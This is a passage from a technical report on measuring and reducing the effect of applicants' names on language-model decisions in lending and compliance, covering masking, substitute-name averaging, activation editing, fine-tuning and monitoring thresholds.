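Most lenders can afford to search for hidden factors. The researchers spent about $5,000 on model fees, or $97 for each effect they found. For 1,000 applications and 100 candidate factors, they estimate $80 to $200 for preparation and $10 to $350 for each model tested, at January 2026 prices. Staff time to judge the results will probably cost more. The search makes most sense before lenders use a model to decide real cases and after major changes, especially when files contain free text such as letters or loan officers' notes.

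Steering requires access to the model's weights (the numbers its developers set in training) and staff who can interpret the results. Steering is hard to justify for a lender that uses a fixed model and hasn't yet run a thorough name-swap test. It is more useful to a bank that retrains an open model, feeds internal representations into another system, or plans to remove group information from the model. Even then, the result doesn't explain what the model has learned. Tripathy and Buckmann also used a tool that tries to split the representation into recognizable features, and found none that corresponded to race.

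A lender without access to the model's weights can still test it under more conditions, as Karvonen and Marks did with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding the company description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the models answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, then returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates (an older Claude model replaced Sonnet 4 in this last test). A lender could similarly add its credit policy to the prompt, tighten the approval standard, and switch reasoning on and off.

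The lender can also ask the model's vendor to run the internal test. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding demographic differences at critical layers does not systematically change decisions. A lender that receives the results should check how large the added differences were, whether the placebos were equally large, and whether the vendor repeated the test with the answer letters swapped.

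## Reducing the effect of names

If a team sees a gap in its name-swap test, it will usually first try masking, which replaces names with neutral placeholders before the model reads the text. Masking works with any model, including a commercial one whose weights the bank can't see. If masking lowers accuracy too much, the team can mask names in only some steps, use ordinary software for some checks, or change the model itself.

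### Masking names

Software replaces each name in the file with a code such as "Company_042". The same party needs the same code in every document, or the model can't link the guarantor on the loan to the same party's signature on the lease. In Cuccarese's procedure, a stored table maps the codes back to the real names after the model answers.

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found early evidence that masking names can improve a model's judgment. They had GPT-3.5 decide whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's share price, then simulated buying the stock after good news and short-selling it after bad news. They tested this strategy on the original headlines and on copies where "Blahblahblah" replaced the names of the company and its products, such as Xbox.

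For headlines from GPT-3.5's training period, trading on the masked versions earned more than trading on the originals, even though the model might have read what happened next, which should have favored the originals. The masked versions earned 31.0 basis points a day against 25.1 in a broad collection of companies (p = 0.066), and 13.8 against 10.7 for companies in the S&P 500 (p = 0.017). Glasserman and Lin attribute this to distraction, meaning that general knowledge of a company interferes with reading the news about it. For example, Facebook's shares fell 0.6% when it said it would not extend European privacy law worldwide. GPT-3.5 called that headline bad news when the company's name was hidden, but good news when it was visible.

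Their breakdown by individual headline fits this result poorly. If each outcome is weighted by how often it occurred, the average return per headline in the broad collection is about 13 basis points with names and −10 without them. For the large companies, it is 3.9 with names and 2.9 without. The advantage of masking may therefore depend on how the strategy combined headlines into daily portfolios, although a regression of returns on the model's scores also favored masking for the large companies. After the training period, the two differences had opposite signs, and neither was significant at the 5% level.

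### What masking costs

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, found that masking made predictions worse. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,488 earnings calls from after October 2023, when its training data ends. The model estimated each company's risk of a credit-rating downgrade from the original transcript and from masked versions, and the researchers compared these estimates with actual downgrades over the next 12 months. The table shows how much the probability of a downgrade rose when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher. Larger figures mean better estimates.

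| What the model read | Rise in downgrade probability |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 6.1 points |
| All names, numbers, dates and places masked | 4.7 points |
| The same, but numbers and dates kept | 5.8 points |
| The same, but names of people and organizations kept | 5.8 points |
| The same, but places kept | 4.9 points |

The third row, which keeps the numbers, is closest to what a bank would do, since a loan file without figures is useless. Hiding only the names worsened predictions by 0.3 points, much less than hiding everything did, but predictions from the original text were still better than those from any masked version.

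Wu and colleagues use layoffs to show why a company's identity can matter. Cutting 10,000 jobs suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a very profitable technology company. Masking turns both cases into the same sentence, in which FIRM_1 lays off NUMBER_1 employees.

The later downgrades could not have been in the model's training data, but earlier news that a company was in difficulty may have been. Some of the advantage of the original text may therefore come from outside information that the model did not cite. For a public company, an analyst could find the same facts and add them with a source. In consumer credit, a lender is not allowed to use the ethnic origin of a surname, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

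Wu and colleagues also found that masking usually raised the model's risk scores. They had it score ten credit-risk factors and compared the results when both the masked and unmasked versions of a transcript contained evidence on a factor. With the simpler of their two masking methods, scores for cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity rose by about three to four percentage points. A bank that starts masking and keeps its old cutoff would flag more companies, so it would need to reset the cutoff using masked files.

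To find the files that masking affects most, a team can use their "anonymization gap". It rescales the original and masked scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then computes

gap = |masked score / ρ − original score|

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores, about 0.90 in this study. If a company scores 1.0 on the original text and 0.45 on the masked text, the gap is |0.45/0.90 − 1.0| = 0.5. When the gap was one standard deviation larger, the masked score's predictive effect was 24% to 37% smaller, depending on the masking method. The calculation needs no data on later outcomes, so a bank can run it at once and send the files with the largest gaps to a person. A large gap doesn't show whether masking removed a bias or a useful fact.

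### Recognition after masking

A model may still recognize the party in a masked file. In Wu and colleagues' simpler method, tagging software found the names to mask, but GPT-4o-mini could still name 67% of the companies. Their second method follows Engelberg and colleagues' entity neutering procedure. One language model masks the text and another tries to identify the company. If it succeeds, the first model rewrites the sentences and the test repeats. This reduced the share of companies identified to 9%.

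Mullins, a co-author of the neutering method, reports that it reduced identification to the level of chance in a sample of more than 500,000 news articles. In the articles that models no longer recognized, the original and rewritten text had the same sentiment more than 90% of the time. The abstract treats the remaining difference as an upper limit on the bias from knowing the future. Wu and colleagues object that the difference persists for text written after the training data ends, so it must partly reflect lost information. For the same reason, it is risky for a bank to take a changed rating as proof that masking removed a bias.

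Masking may hide less from newer models. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, masked names, people, dates and price moves in 400 sets of company news, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. Commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets. An open model was right 32% of the time. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents, ten models together identified both the stock and the date in at most 1.5% of masked cases, but that task is much harder than choosing one company from four.

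A model may recognize a company whose name has been removed without this changing its answer. In Dehkordi and colleagues' test, restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the model that recognized the most companies. But a bank can't assume that removing the name hides the company, so it should repeat the recognition test with the model it uses. If the model recognizes many companies, the bank can look for the details that identify them. Market value and sector identify most of the largest American companies, so Cuccarese expressed financial figures relative to the sector.

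For a loan applicant, it matters more whether the model can still infer ethnicity or gender from the masked file. The tester should ask the model to guess both in a separate session. Pronouns, a college or a neighborhood may be enough for it to do so. When Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to résumés without names, models favored candidates linked to historically Black colleges.

### Masking for similarity search

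Banks also use embeddings to find past cases that resemble a new one. If the embeddings mostly reflect names, a search for cases like Hosseini's may return those of other customers named Hosseini instead of those with similar payments.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, tested how names affect the similarity scores of 14 embedding models. They used ten sets of three short passages: an original, a paraphrase with different names, and a different story with the original names. They measured how often the paraphrase scored as more similar to the original than the different story did, where chance would be 50%. Thirteen of the 14 models did worse than chance. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 21% with the names included and 100% after the researchers deleted them.

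These passages were designed to mislead the models, so the result exaggerates how much masking helps in ordinary use. In a more realistic test on 1,600 machine-written summaries, deleting names raised the rank correlation with human ratings only from 0.366 to 0.382 for the same OpenAI model, and lowered it from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite.

A bank can check its search by running it with and without names and counting how many results share the customer's surname. It should keep a separate name index for the customer's own earlier alerts, since masking names would make those harder to find.

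### Partial masking

Most compliance work needs the name at some point, so a bank can mask it only in the steps that involve judgment. In due diligence, for example, the first step uses the real name to find the company's registration, court records and sanctions matches. The next step rates the risk from a masked file of the confirmed records, and software then restores the name for the final report.

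If the model can search databases itself, the software has to translate names in both the model's requests and the results. The system in *From Knowing to Doing* turns codes into real tickers when the model requests data, then masks the result before the model reads it. A tester can check such a system by searching for real names in the log of everything the model received.

The team can also replace the name with verified facts. In the layoffs example, "FIRM_1" becomes "a retailer with three years of losses" or "a software company with rising profits". The model gets the relevant context without the company's reputation. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) uses this kind of selective masking on analysts' reports, hiding the company's name and the analyst's target price but keeping other forecasts and explanations. The bank should fill in the same list of facts for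 every file, because the choice of facts can bring back the name effect, for example if staff look up political connections only for suppliers with Uzbek names.

Another option is to average the model's judgments over several substitute names, which avoids the odd wording of placeholders. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) also replaces real names with other names, to keep the model from connecting a text with events in its training data.

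Suppose a model gives the supplier Karimov Fittings a risk score of 58 out of 100, and the bank looks more closely at any supplier that scores 50 or more. The team then has the model score the same file with each of six other surnames in place of Karimov.

| Substitute surname | Risk rating |
|---|---|
| Bradley | 44 |
| Benson | 46 |
| García | 47 |
| Nguyen | 49 |
| Yusupov | 53 |
| Ergashev | 55 |
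| Average | 49 |

The average is below the cutoff, so Karimov Fittings passes. A supplier named Bradley Fittings with the same file would also get 49 instead of 44, because the bank uses the same six names for everyone. Averaging gives the two suppliers the same rating but doesn't remove the effect of Uzbek names, which now raises every supplier's rating a little.

*A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (2023) replaces a model's internal representation of a name with the center of a region containing similar names. Bill Gates, for instance, becomes a blend that includes Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos. This keeps useful information, such as that the person runs a technology company. But if the bank replaced Karimov only with the other two Uzbek surnames, the average would be 54 and the supplier would still fail. Substituting similar names removes the effect of one notorious family,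 but equalizing the effect of origin requires names from many origins.

Averaging takes six runs instead of one, and an average of 49 is very close to the cutoff. If ratings under one name vary between runs with a standard deviation of 6, the average of six runs has a standard error of about 2.4. Running each name four times reduces the standard error to about 1.2 but takes 24 runs.

### Fixed rules and cited evidence

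Ordinary software can answer some of the questions in a file by computing a debt-to-income ratio, looking up a country on an official list or, as in the sanctions design described earlier, comparing dates of birth. A name can't influence these results once the software has the right inputs. If a language model extracts the inputs from the documents, the tester should run a name swap on that step too, because the model might classify the same deposit as salary under one name and as unexplained income under another. The main drawback is that someone has to write the rules and keep them current.

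For judgments that can't be turned into rules, the bank can require the model to quote a passage from the file for every claim. Software then checks that each quotation appears in the file. This catches statements such as "the owners may have political connections" when nothing in the file supports them.

A quotation check can't detect when a name changes how a model interprets a passage. Wu and colleagues tested ten credit-risk factors and required an exact quotation for every score. They estimate that about 59% of the predictive loss from masking came from different interpretations of the same passages, and the rest from changes in which passages the model cited. A name might similarly lead a model to treat "irregular monthly income" as a serious concern rather than a minor remark, even though it quotes the phrase accurately in both cases. Testers should therefore compare the scores attached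 to each quotation across matched pairs.

Instructions alone are less reliable. Anti-bias prompts failed or backfired in several of the credit tests, and MortarBench's stricter review procedure helped some models more than others. Telling a model to ignore what it remembers can also fail. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which models still recalled economic data after the researchers masked the text or told the models to respect a historical cutoff date.

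### Fine-tuning

If a bank can train the model, it can use many pairs of examples that differ only in the name and have the same right answer. *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction* (2025) describes earlier methods that mask names during training so that the model learns to rely on context. The paper concerns software that identifies how two named parties are connected.

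There is less evidence for financial judgments. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes a study by Gao, Jiang and Yan that used fine-tuning to correct models' tendency to project past stock returns into the future. The study suggests that training can correct a consistent error in financial forecasts, but it did not concern names.

Fine-tuning needs reliable answers to train on. If the bank uses its own past decisions, the model may learn any effect that names had on its staff. The tester should check the result with names and types of files that were not in the training data, since a model could learn to treat 40 familiar surnames equally and still treat others differently. Training for any other purpose can also bring back differences between names, as the Bank of England researchers found with Gemma.

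### Removing group information inside the model

Karvonen and Marks changed the model's calculations instead of its training. They used synthetic prompts to find a direction in the internal representation that separates two groups, such as Black and White candidates, and measured each group's average position along it. While the model read a résumé, they moved its position to the midpoint between those averages:

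new representation = v − (p − b) × u

Here v is the original representation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, p is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint. If the group averages are 3 and 7, b is 5. A résumé at 6.4 moves back by 1.4, and one at 3.2 moves forward by 1.8, so both end at 5. The researchers did this for race and gender at every token in every layer.

In four open models, the remaining gaps in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also reduced the gaps caused by college affiliations, although the researchers had built the directions from prompts that signaled race in other ways. Where the models had initially shown little bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

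The change lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler version that set the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model reads bank statements, so a lender would also have to compare the model's accuracy on real files before and after the change.

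The experiment covered hiring decisions involving two races and two genders. A lender worried about Armenian surnames would need to find and test a new direction, and the benefit might be smaller, as Cook and Kazinnik found with loan decisions. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### What human reviewers can catch

A reviewer who compares the model's output with the file can catch an invented transaction, a conviction that belongs to another Karimov or a miscalculated ratio. But a name effect is difficult to spot because the reviewer sees the output for only one name and may share the model's associations with it.

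Summaries make the effect of names harder to reduce, because a reviewer who reads only the summary doesn't see the facts it left out. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models summarize résumés. They found meaningful differences in the summaries more often when they changed cues to the applicant's race than when they changed cues to gender.

Reviewers can judge more independently if they see the masked file first and record a rating before they see the model's. They then compare the two ratings and reveal the real name only to confirm identity or check a cited record. This takes longer, so a bank might reserve it for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include files the model cleared, because customers rarely complain about decisions in their favor.

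### Release and monitoring

Before testing a system, the bank should write down which results would block its release. The table gives example limits for a model that recommends whether to approve loans, but each bank has to choose its own.

| Check | Example limit | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in denials between name groups | Whole 90% interval within 1 percentage point | Do not release |
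| Gap in refusals and unreadable answers | Whole 90% interval within 1 point | Fix the prompt or send these files to staff |
| Group guessed correctly from masked files | No more than 5 points above chance | Mask more details, then retest |
| Accuracy lost through masking | No more than 1 point | Add verified facts to the file |
| Quotations missing from the file | No more than 1 in 200 | Reject the output and rerun |

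A bank can still release a model that exceeds the recognition limit if the decisions are equal, but the bank is then relying on the model not to use what it can infer. Dehkordi and colleagues set a recognition limit of 40% before their test. All the commercial models exceeded it, so the researchers labeled those results as specific to the models tested.

The team should use one set of files to choose among prompts and masking methods, then run the final test once on files nobody has used. If it tries 12 prompts and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that prompt will look better than it is, because its small gap will be partly due to chance. Dehkordi and colleagues saw this effect in a trading model, where the correlation between its predictions and the day's price moves fell from 0.065 in the last period they used for selection to 0.020 in the sealed test period.

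The bank should repeat the full name-swap test after any change to the model, prompt, credit policy, search system or masking software. The test has to run on the whole system because gaps can come from how its parts interact. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, for example, a company description undid the effect of anti-bias instructions.

Providers can also change a hosted model without notice, so a smaller test is needed on a regular schedule. If 5% of pairs are discordant, a weekly test of 200 new pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 4.4 percentage points, which makes it useful for catching sudden failures. Combining five weeks of results from different files lowers the detectable gap to about 2 points.

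When a test result crosses a limit, the bank should return to the last approved version or have staff decide the cases. It should then rerun, with other names, the decisions made since the last successful test and have someone reconsider those that change. It can do this only if it kept each file, the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, the masked text and the full output.

The records should also cover the testing. Dehkordi and colleagues froze their analysis plan with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and entered later changes in a dated log. They counted every variant they tried, 545 by the time they evaluated their trading strategies, and logged each time anyone opened the test data. They also disclosed that an AI research assistant had looked at two statistics from the test period before they designed a follow-up analysis. A bank that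 keeps similar records can show a reviewer how many versions it tried and rejected before the one it released.
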